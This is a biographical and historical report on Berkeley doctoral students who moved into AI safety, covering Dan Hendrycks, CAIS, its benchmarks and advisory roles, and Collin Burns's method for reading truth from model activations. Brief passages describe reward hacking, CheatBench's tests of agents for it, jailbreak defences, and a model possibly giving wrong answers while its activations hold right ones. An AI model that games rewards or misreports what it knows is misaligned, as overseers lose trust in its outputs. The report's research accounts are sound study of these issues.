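# Career paths of UC Berkeley statistics and security doctoral students into AI safety

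## The two Berkeley groups and how a doctorate there works

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of control. Several of the better-known people in the field did their doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley. Some studied under Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose home department is statistics. Others came from the computer security groups of David Wagner and Dawn Song, both professors in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS).

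Their careers then diverged. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. Nicholas Carlini went to Google and then to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Collin Burns worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for Anthropic, and spent four days in the US government. Eric Wallace, Erik Jones and Alexander Wei became known for finding weaknesses in language models, the technology behind chatbots, and took company jobs. Steinhardt himself became chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

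### What the doctorate involves

An American PhD in computer science or statistics is more like a first research job than a long course of lectures. Students can enter straight from a bachelor's degree. They take classes for a year or two, then spend the remaining years on research under a professor, called the doctoral adviser. They finish by writing a dissertation, a book-length account of that research, which in computer science is often a set of papers already published. Hendrycks's dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), combines nine papers on the reliability and values of AI models with a list of open problems that he wrote with others.

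The adviser matters more than any class. New EECS students start with a temporary adviser while they attend research group meetings and try small projects, and they must choose a permanent adviser by the end of their second semester, according to UC Berkeley EECS's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024). Anyone who cannot find one loses the right to continue. The permanent adviser supervises the research, helps to find funding, judges when the dissertation is ready and chairs the committee of professors that approves it. Students may change advisers later, and quite a few do. They may also have two at once, which suits a topic that falls between two specialities and often shows on the dissertation's title page as a pair of co-chairs. Statistics programmes can leave the choice until later. At UC Davis, students usually pick an adviser in the second or third year, according to the university's *Ph.D.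 Program in Statistics*.

Doctoral students take their exams in the first half of the program. EECS students complete 24 units of graded coursework, about six to eight courses, including some outside their speciality. They also take an oral preliminary exam, which a faculty panel marks from 0 to 10. The pass mark is 6, and students normally get two attempts. They take the qualifying exam around the third year. According to UC Berkeley's *About the Program*, the examiners must decide whether the student is "clearly an expert" in the chosen areas and will very likely produce an acceptable dissertation. Students who pass can advance to candidacy, when little but the dissertation remains, and must spend at least two semesters in candidacy before graduating.

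EECS sets a target of 11 semesters, or five and a half years, for the whole degree. For statistics, UC Santa Cruz's *Statistical Science Requirements* allow five years, three of them before candidacy. Individual times vary widely. Hendrycks, for example, finished his bachelor's degree in 2018 and his doctorate in the spring of 2022.

The EECS department promises its doctoral students full support for as long as they make good progress, covering tuition, fees, health insurance and a stipend or salary. After the first year, the money usually comes as wages for a research post of up to 20 hours a week, most often with the student's adviser, so paid work and dissertation research largely coincide. Every student must also teach for 30 hours, apparently counted as weekly hours, since a standard half-time teaching post is 20 hours a week for a semester.

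A doctoral student with an outside fellowship depends less on the adviser's grants, and several of the students discussed here had one. Hendrycks, in *ML Safety*, a seminar talk notice, credited the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship and the AI Fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety. Wallace held an Apple fellowship, according to *Eric Wallace*, a speaker biography from the computing association USENIX.

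Doctoral students usually get their chance to work in industry during the summer. Most EECS students spend their summers on research with Berkeley faculty, but others spend one or more at an industrial or governmental laboratory, according to UC Berkeley EECS. The department discourages outside jobs during term, at least in the early years. A summer post lets the company and the student assess each other for several months, with no commitment on either side. Wallace's USENIX biography, written while he was a doctoral student, lists time at Google, Meta's research laboratory FAIR and the Allen Institute for AI.

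A student can also leave without the doctorate. Courses taken for a Berkeley master's degree may also count toward the PhD, so someone who stops after a few years may leave with a master's. To withdraw, a student submits a form and tells the graduate adviser. Returning is harder. The department does not guarantee readmission, and an applicant must explain what has changed and provide a letter from a professor who offers both supervision and funding. Under these rules, a student who leaves for a company in the third year gives up a funded place and the doctorate, with some chance of recovering them.

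In machine learning, the loss can be smaller than it looks because employers can read a student's published papers before the student has a degree. Burns was in his second year when he gave the interview *Collin Burns on Alignment Research and Discovering Latent*, about a paper he had written with two Berkeley professors. The paper appeared at a conference in 2023. The first paper on Burns's list, from 2024, has OpenAI researchers as co-authors.

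These are the rules from roughly 2022 to 2024. Carlini finished in 2018 under an earlier version, and the department changed its coursework requirements for students entering in or after autumn 2021, so small details do not apply to everyone.

### Steinhardt's group and the security groups

Steinhardt joined the statistics department in autumn 2019, after a doctorate at Stanford and a period at OpenAI. He also has an appointment in EECS, and his biography for a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, *Jacob Steinhardt*, 2025) lists both departments. He studies how to make machine learning systems reliable and keep them in line with what people want.

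Statistics is a reasonable home for that work because the standard theory of machine learning is a statistical theory. It deals with models that meet new data much like the data they learned from, and Steinhardt studies what happens when the new data are different. In his entry in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, he argues that accuracy on a fixed test set cannot show how a model will perform when conditions change. He lists three lines of work. The first is robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual, corrupted or chosen by an attacker. The second is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the goal its designers wrote down while defeating the purpose they had in mind. The third is how people can oversee models too large and too widely used for any one person to follow in detail.

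Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*, a funder's profile from 2023, adds forecasting and interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, to the group's research topics. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* includes papers on how language models process false examples in their instructions, on breaking an image model's internal representation into parts people can describe in words, and on bias in models of proteins. A student who joined this group could learn quite varied skills, though most of the work involved probing a trained model to find out how it behaves and why.

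Wagner and Song came to AI from computer security, where researchers assume that somebody is trying to break the system. Song has worked on software and network security, applied cryptography, blockchains and machine learning. The part of the field that matters most for these careers is adversarial machine learning, the study of how machine learning systems fail under deliberate attack. Carlini's 2018 dissertation under Wagner, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, traces the problem to spam filters, which spammers tried to evade as soon as engineers trained them. The same problem arose in image recognition, where an attacker can make a model mistake one object for another by changing pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

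By 2024 the security work had moved on to chatbots. Wagner (2024), in *Security for Large Language Models*, a talk on research by many people at Berkeley, sorted the dangers by the model's role. It may be a target for attackers, a tool that criminals use against others, or a "fool" that weakens security because people rely on it when they should not. The funders he thanked included Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and CAIS, so by then CAIS, a non-profit led by a recent Berkeley graduate, was helping to pay for research at Berkeley.

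Wagner and Song run separate groups, and counting them as one is a convenience. They belong to the same department and work on overlapping problems, and Song sat on Carlini's dissertation committee. The division between the security side and Steinhardt's is also loose. Steinhardt chaired Hendrycks's committee with Song as co-chair, and Hendrycks defined reliability as holding up in the face of "adversarial or novel events", which covers both the attackers studied on the security side and the unfamiliar data studied on Steinhardt's. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was written by people from both sides, Hendrycks and Steinhardt at Berkeley and Carlini, by then at Google, together with John Schulman of OpenAI. It sets out four research problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering models, and reducing the hazards that arise when people put models to use.

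The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the EECS professor Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, is separate from both groups. Its doctoral graduates took a partly different route, to Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the safety non-profits FAR.AI and METR, and faculty posts at universities such as MIT. CHAI overlaps somewhat with the two groups, as it counts Hendrycks among its alumni and Steinhardt and Song among its affiliates.

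### Which department enrolled them

Most of Steinhardt's students followed here seem to have been doctoral students in EECS. The word "statistics" in this report's title refers to his home department.

A Berkeley dissertation states the degree on its title page, which identifies the doctorate for three of the six former students. Hendrycks, Carlini and Wei all submitted theirs for a doctorate in computer science, one of the two doctorates that EECS awards. Steinhardt and Nika Haghtalab, an EECS professor, co-chaired Wei's dissertation, *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments* (2023). Zane's *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes* (2026) is also about neural networks, but its title page lists a doctorate in statistics, which the other department awards.

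The evidence for the other three is indirect. Wallace's advisers were Song and Dan Klein, both in EECS, so a computer science programme is by far the most likely. Burns worked with Klein and Steinhardt, which is slightly weaker evidence for the same programme. Jones's programme is the least certain. He published with Steinhardt and Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher in EECS, but co-authors are weak evidence of where a student enrolled.

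EECS rules would have allowed Steinhardt to advise its doctoral students in more than one way. The department accepts an adviser from another Berkeley department by special request if it lacks the expertise. Professors with only an affiliate appointment in EECS can co-advise a student but cannot be the sole adviser. It is unclear which rule applied to Steinhardt in a given year. Hendrycks, Burns and Wei each had a second adviser from EECS, so they would have met the stricter rule for affiliates in any case.

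### Choice of cases and dates

The cases cover people who are prominent and whose careers are well documented, so they are a poor sample of Berkeley's doctoral students, or even of these professors' students. Someone who took an ordinary engineering job, or who does safety research inside a company without publishing, is much less likely to be noticed. The cases can show how particular people's careers developed, but anyone who reads only about prominent careers will overestimate how often this training leads to AI safety.

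Dates and job titles come from dissertations, personal pages, employers and established news organisations. Websites that assemble career profiles automatically contain errors, so this report does not take dates from them. Official pages are also updated unevenly. CHAI's page for Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a CHAI graduate, lists him as an assistant professor at MIT in the heading but describes him as about to start there in July 2021 in the text below. Steinhardt is an assistant professor in a funder's 2023 profile and an associate professor in a 2025 conference biography, and both were presumably correct when published. Where a dissertation exists, it is the safest source because its title page gives the semester, the degree and the names of the committee.

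## Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks came to Berkeley from the University of Chicago and worked under Song and Steinhardt. He finished his doctorate in 2022 and went almost directly to running his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, which began that year. By then many machine learning researchers knew him for his benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score and compare models.

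### Before Berkeley

Hendrycks's first paper was about activation functions and had nothing to do with safety. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function, which sets how much of the signal goes on to the next layer. The usual choice in 2016 was the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hendrycks disliked its sharp corner at zero because smooth functions had tended to work better in machine learning. His replacement, the GELU, multiplies the total x by Φ(x), the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Large positive totals pass almost unchanged, large negative ones become almost zero, and totals near zero pass in part.

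Hendrycks found the GELU function in the first week of his first internship, he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had decided to write one ordinary paper before he turned to safety, "just to show I can learn the ropes", and it became his most cited. BERT, GPT-3 and the Vision Transformers all use the GELU, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Dan Hendrycks*.

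If his memory is right, Hendrycks had settled on safety about two years before he had a Berkeley adviser. He was looking back from 2024, and people often tidy up their own histories, but another of his papers from 2016 supports his account. He wrote it with Kevin Gimpel, a researcher in Chicago, and it gives a simple way to detect when a classifier faces an input unlike anything in its training data. That is a safety problem close to the ones Steinhardt's group later worked on. Berkeley deserves some credit for how well Hendrycks did this work, but probably not for his interest in it.

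He also said he learned to do research mostly in computer vision, where people cared much more about how well a method performed than whether it had elegant mathematical properties. "You look at the number," he said. A researcher who judges methods this way will care a great deal about how the field measures performance.

### ImageNet-C

In 2019, Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University published ImageNet-C, a benchmark that measures the robustness of image classifiers. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and throughout the 2010s researchers judged classifiers by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich damaged those pictures in 15 ways, including camera noise, blur, fog, frost and heavy JPEG compression. They applied each kind of damage at five strengths, so the benchmark contains 75 damaged copies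 of the same set. Models must not train on the damaged pictures.

Some kinds of damage are much harder to cope with than others, and a plain average of error rates would hide this. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compared every model with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. For each kind of damage, they added up the model's error rates at the five strengths and divided the sum by AlexNet's sum:

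corruption error = (model's errors over five strengths) ÷ (AlexNet's errors over five strengths)

The final score is the average over all 15 kinds, as a percentage. AlexNet gets 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, scored 76.7, and the larger networks tested reached the 60s.

Most of the gain in those figures came from the newer networks being better at clean pictures too. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each network lost when the pictures were damaged, and on that measure the ResNets were hardly better than AlexNet. Years of work on accuracy had done very little for robustness, and it took a separate test to show this. Later vision models, trained on far more pictures and with deliberate distortion, brought the score down to around 30. ImageNet-C is now mostly of historical interest, since safety researchers have largely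 moved on to language models.

### MMLU and MATH

Hendrycks's next two well-known benchmarks were for language models, and his co-authors on both included his two advisers and Collin Burns. MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, appeared in September 2020, a few months after OpenAI described GPT-3. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand, largely from free online practice material for real exams.

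Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Usually, the researcher shows the model five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new one, and takes the letter the model rates as most probable as its answer. The score is the average accuracy. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model tuned for answering questions, scored highest at 48.9%. GPT-3's accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry, about the same as guessing.

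By 2024 the strongest models scored around 90% on MMLU, leaving little room for higher scores. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked the questions that year and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, so a model could get a perfect score only by giving some wrong answers. Developers still quote MMLU, mostly for small models or for comparison with old ones, but a difference of a point or two between leading models means very little.

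MATH followed in 2021. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Each problem comes with a worked solution that ends in a marked final answer. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. It does not grade the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a lucky answer or lose it for a slip at the end. The best model scored 6.9%. The team also tested a few people for comparison. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

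The team concluded that building larger models alone would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. This forecast proved too pessimistic. In June 2022, about 15 months later, Google's Minerva, a very large language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, scored 50.3% on MATH. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in 2024, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models.

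In a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Hendrycks said that computing power and data had driven nearly all recent progress in AI, and that companies' secret techniques mattered fairly little. His team had compared the benchmark scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the computing power used to train them, and found a correlation of roughly 95%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

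In 2024, when AI models were close to top scores on the older tests, CAIS and Scale AI, a company that labels training data for AI developers, set out to write a test that no model could pass. They asked specialists around the world for the hardest questions they could write in their fields and offered $500,000 in prizes. They first tried each submission on several leading models, and human reviewers then considered only the questions those models got wrong. The final version of the test, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions, most of which require a short, exact answer.

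Long Phan of CAIS and many co-authors described the exam in January 2025. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The rise is real but a little smaller than the two figures suggest. The organisers had removed questions that existing models could answer, which partly explains the very low first score. "With tools" usually means that the model can search the web and run code, which the models in the original paper did not do. The exam also contained mistakes. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted the official answer in about 29% of them. CAIS and Scale AI have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, as measured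 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Hendrycks wanted people to notice how fast AI models improve, and even a benchmark that lasts two years gives the public a simple measure of that. It is less clear that such tests help make models safe, because MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam measure knowledge and reasoning, which AI companies want to improve whether or not their models are safe.

### Founding a non-profit

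Hendrycks started CAIS in 2022 with Oliver Zhang, who managed the organisation while Hendrycks directed it. Open Philanthropy, which had funded part of Hendrycks's doctorate, gave it about $5 million for general support in November 2022. By the time of a 2023 TIME profile, CAIS had more than a dozen employees. Some of its early researchers had worked with Hendrycks on the benchmarks. Two of them, the MMLU co-authors Mantas Mazeika and Steven Basart, have co-authored CAIS papers as recently as April 2026.

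The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes its work on its website as research, field-building and the promotion of safety standards. Field-building means working to increase the number, skill and resources of people in a research field. At CAIS, it includes courses and a shared computing cluster for safety researchers.

Hendrycks says he chose a non-profit mainly because the job is broad. "Preventing extreme risks from AI requires more than just technical work," he writes on the same site, so CAIS deals with several academic disciplines, public bodies, companies, and the general public. A new assistant professor could do some of that, but universities grant tenure mostly for research papers, and a campaign aimed at legislators would not have counted for much. Hendrycks does not make this comparison himself; it is an inference from how universities work.

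Hendrycks objects to the way AI companies compete. He told TIME that he considered competitive pressures "the largest risk factor", meaning that firms racing one another will spend less time on safety than they should. Anyone who makes a company's models better also helps that company race. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has a research rule that reflects this concern. According to its *Research Projects*, CAIS staff do not pursue safety improvements that come from making a model more capable in general. A company would find the rule hard to adopt, because it wants to sell models that are both more capable and better behaved.

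The rule also fits his view of computing power. If most scores rise with the computing power used in training, then any kind of safety that rises with general ability will improve anyway as companies spend more on training. A small non-profit adds something only by working on kinds of safety that would not improve this way. It is hard to tell in advance which kinds those are, since a method that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful.

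Several CAIS projects show what research the rule still allows. In 2023 Hendrycks and his colleagues introduced representation engineering, which looks for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty and uses them to monitor or steer the model. In 2024 they introduced circuit breakers, a form of extra training that makes a model harder to trick by building refusal more deeply into it. Tamper-resistant training, from the same year, tries to stop people who download a model from removing its safeguards. CAIS also continued to make benchmarks. CheatBench, from September 2026, tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for reward hacking, one of Steinhardt's research interests.

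### The Statement on AI Risk

CAIS became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did Dawn Song and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. A one-sentence statement that proposes no law and commits nobody to anything is also much easier to sign, especially for executives whose companies would have to obey the law. About 350 people had signed at its release. TIME reported more than 500 later that year, and CAIS now counts over 700.

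There are two accounts of how the best-known signatories came to sign. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced Hendrycks as having organised the whole effort. VentureBeat, a technology news site, credited Elon Musk with a key role in persuading AI leaders to sign. Hendrycks told TIME that he did not meet Musk until he was well into the interviews for a post at Musk's AI company, xAI. Both accounts may be true if Musk talked to executives he already knew while CAIS collected the names, but there is little evidence for Musk's part.

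The statement made it respectable for officials and journalists to discuss extinction from AI. There is less evidence that it changed what the signatories' companies did. Around the same time, Hendrycks warned that competition between these companies would get worse.

### Advising xAI and Scale AI

In the spring of 2023, after reports that Musk was about to start an AI company, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, warned that another competitor would leave developers with less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior member of the new company, xAI, to ask how it planned to handle the problem. The exchange turned into a recruitment process, and xAI named Hendrycks its safety adviser when it launched in July. He believed his graduate research on safety had helped him get the post.

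When Hendrycks became Musk's adviser, he led CAIS, a non-profit that had just criticised the founding of Musk's company, xAI. He did not withdraw the criticism. He told TIME that he expected xAI to become a leading company anyway because of Musk's money, and that he would rather advise it on safety than not. He kept his job at CAIS, took a salary of $1 a year from xAI and held no shares in it.

Critics of the appointment were not much concerned with the salary. One critic quoted by VentureBeat saw the appointment as more evidence that people with money and influence determine where technology goes. On that view, the problem is that a company benefits from the reputation of a well-known safety researcher, whatever it pays him.

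Hendrycks played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He was also an investor in Gray Swan AI, which builds tools for checking AI models for risks. Opponents argued that the bill would enrich him by creating customers for such tools. Hendrycks responded that he would sell his stake and continue advising Gray Swan without pay (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, *Fortune*). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

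Hendrycks's promise to sell the stake removed the clearest conflict, but he made it only after critics had raised the issue. When he also became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, he announced the terms himself. He again had no equity, and the post paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

Hendrycks earns $13 a year in total from the two companies he advises and owns no part of either, so he will not get rich from their success. But he has worked closely with one of them, Scale AI. The company was CAIS's partner on Humanity's Last Exam, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in March 2025. Wang and several others from Scale AI also co-authored the Remote Labor Index, a CAIS benchmark from October 2025 that measures how much paid remote work AI can do. None of this is improper, and non-profits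 often need a partner with money and staff. But a token salary cannot show how independent an adviser is, because CAIS also had something to lose if he and Scale AI fell out.

### The missing Grok 4 report

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at that point, without a system card, the report in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model and the dangers it found. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the omission mattered because xAI and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish information about their models' abilities and risks. OpenAI and Google had also drawn criticism for late reports, but they had eventually published them.

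Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his criticism, but outsiders could not answer his questions. Users had also found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. An earlier version had praised Adolf Hitler the same month, and xAI had apologised.

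Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Such tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and their value to the public depends on whether people know what the testers asked and how the model did. xAI published a short model card in August, some weeks after the release.

This is the best public evidence of what Hendrycks achieved as an adviser, and it is mixed. The company had apparently done some of the testing he cared about, and he may be part of the reason. But it did not publish the tests on time, even though its safety adviser ran an organisation that promotes safety standards. An adviser can only make recommendations, and one who stays on good terms with a company will usually object in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether he argued for a report and lost or did not press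 the point.

### New leadership and work on national security

CAIS expanded in June 2026 and appointed Devin Kim to the new post of president, responsible for its research and strategy. Hendrycks remained executive director. Kim had been an engineer at Scale AI and then an early employee at xAI, where he led work on tools for post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model already trained on a large body of text. He had therefore worked at both of the companies Hendrycks was advising, and he had already co-authored two CAIS papers that spring.

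At the same time, CAIS set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. Its task is to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions understand and use advanced AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Isaac Harris, who spent 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security, became the institute's director. Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Secretary of Commerce, became chief operating officer.

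Hendrycks had held the view behind the institute for years, although its work looks far removed from benchmarks. In 2023 he told TIME that the companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction" and that the most dangerous race would be between armed forces. He estimated an 80% chance that such a race would end in a catastrophe killing most or all of humanity, a personal judgement with no calculation behind it that others could check. This view explains why he would want people with military experience on his staff. By helping the Pentagon to acquire and use advanced AI, the institute may make that use safer, but it may also speed up the race that Hendrycks fears.

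### The break with the companies

In September 2026, Hendrycks criticized some of the people who build AI, arguing in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Under this theory, if AI systems can be happy and companies can copy them cheaply, a very large number of happy machines could outweigh any number of people.

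A utilitarian can reply that nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, that extinction would be an enormous and irreversible loss by any ordinary measure, and that a person can care about the welfare of machines without wanting them to replace humans. CAIS itself published a paper in April 2026 on measuring and improving what it calls the functional pleasure and pain of AIs. So the dispute is about whether people at the companies would accept a serious risk to humanity for the sake of machine welfare, a factual question that depends on what they believe and how much power they have.

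On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, after the company had warned that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the signatories as a rare coalition, and they were an unusual mixture. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also noted the Nobel and Turing prize winners among them. Other signatories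 were Dietterich, Hendrycks's co-author on ImageNet-C, and Babuschkin, who had helped to bring him to xAI.

About 430 people had signed the three-sentence statement by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), a report on the Swiss news site watson. The statement condemns a particular company, Anthropic, whereas the 2023 statement, which Anthropic's chief executive signed, warned of a danger. The number of signatures shows that distrust of Anthropic was widespread among people who otherwise disagree about AI. Only a comparison of the company's pledges can settle whether it weakened them.

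Hendrycks also stopped advising companies on the day CAIS signed. At *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit that Wednesday, the moderator of his panel, Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). By then he had advised xAI for more than three years, a role he had defended as a way to improve the company from the inside.

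On the panel, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, which produce new leading models. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, make them more reliable, fix the weaknesses that let users get round safeguards, and help repair the software that runs critical infrastructure. Narrow systems such as voice models or AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's protein-structure prediction program) would be exempt. Hendrycks said that he had once preferred narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. He thought the US midterm elections had shown politicians how strongly voters felt about AI.

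Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The objection is strong if almost anyone could carry out a forbidden training run, because the authorities would then have to watch almost everyone who owned a lot of computers. It is much weaker while the largest runs need giant data centres that only a few companies can afford. Felix Choussat proposed a narrower approach in *AI Frontiers*, the magazine that published Hendrycks's essay. He argued that the United States and China could give auditors full access to the major AI companies and would not need futuristic technology to detect cheating.

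Inspecting a few companies is very different from surveilling the public. But Hendrycks asked for an indefinite pause, and Hodak's objection gets stronger over time. As chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, a model that needs a giant data centre today may need only a much smaller one in several years. The authorities would then have to lower the limit and watch more people, or let the pause lapse.

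## Collin Burns, from Berkeley to OpenAI, Anthropic and four days in government

Collin Burns is the second author, after Hendrycks, of MMLU and MATH, two benchmarks with answer keys. He has since worked mainly on cases where an AI system gives answers that nobody can check, first as a doctoral student at Berkeley, then at OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates the most capable models, but dropped him within days.

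### A doctorate he probably did not finish

Burns first became known for competitive Rubik's Cube solving. According to his website, he broke the world record for a single solve in 2015 with a time of 5.25 seconds. At Berkeley he worked with Steinhardt and Dan Klein, and like Hendrycks he held an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

Burns very probably left Berkeley without a doctorate. OpenAI's *Virtual Event* (2024), a notice for a talk he gave that February, describes him as "a PhD student at Berkeley" before he joined the company, but gives the year his co-speaker, Pavel Izmailov, defended a doctorate at New York University. Burns's own website lists papers but no degree or dissertation. The dates also fit an early departure, since he was still in his second year around the time his main Berkeley paper came out in December 2022, and he was working at OpenAI by the end of 2023.

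### Reading answers from inside a model

A model trained to imitate human writing will repeat human mistakes. If developers instead train it to produce answers that people rate highly, it may produce errors that the raters fail to notice. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems by looking for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output, instead of in what the model writes.

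Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false, but they do not give the method the correct answer. They run both through the model and record the activations at the last word.

The two sets of activations differ in a way unrelated to truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example, and do the same for "No". What remains should mostly reflect whether the statement is true.

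They then train a probe, a tiny classifier that takes activations as its input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat as the probability that the statement is true. The language model itself does not change. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

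loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Here p(yes) is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p(no) is its probability that the "No" version is true. The first term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. The second term penalises hedging. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is consistent but has a loss of 0.25. Without the consistency term, a probe could get zero loss by giving every statement a probability of 0.

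To get an answer, the researchers average p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 in the example, so the answer is "Yes". But a probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would have the same loss, so the formula separates the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and his co-authors scored both ways of labeling the groups and reported the better one, which made slight use of the correct answers even though the method was meant to need none. They also described a way to avoid this.

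They tested six models that anyone could download: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The ten datasets covered sentiment in film and product reviews, news topics, whether one sentence follows from another, short-story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The baseline was ordinary prompting, which takes the model's most probable answer, as on MMLU. They improved it by adjusting it to choose each answer half the time.

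The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the adjusted prompting. These averages exclude T0, which its developers had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method fell well short of what the activations allowed. The probes beat prompting by almost 13 points on T5, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement, but did about two points worse than prompting on RoBERTa.

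In a more telling test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. This barely affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy under ordinary prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused the drop, though it is also possible that the model was giving wrong answers while its activations still contained the right ones.

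### What else a probe can find

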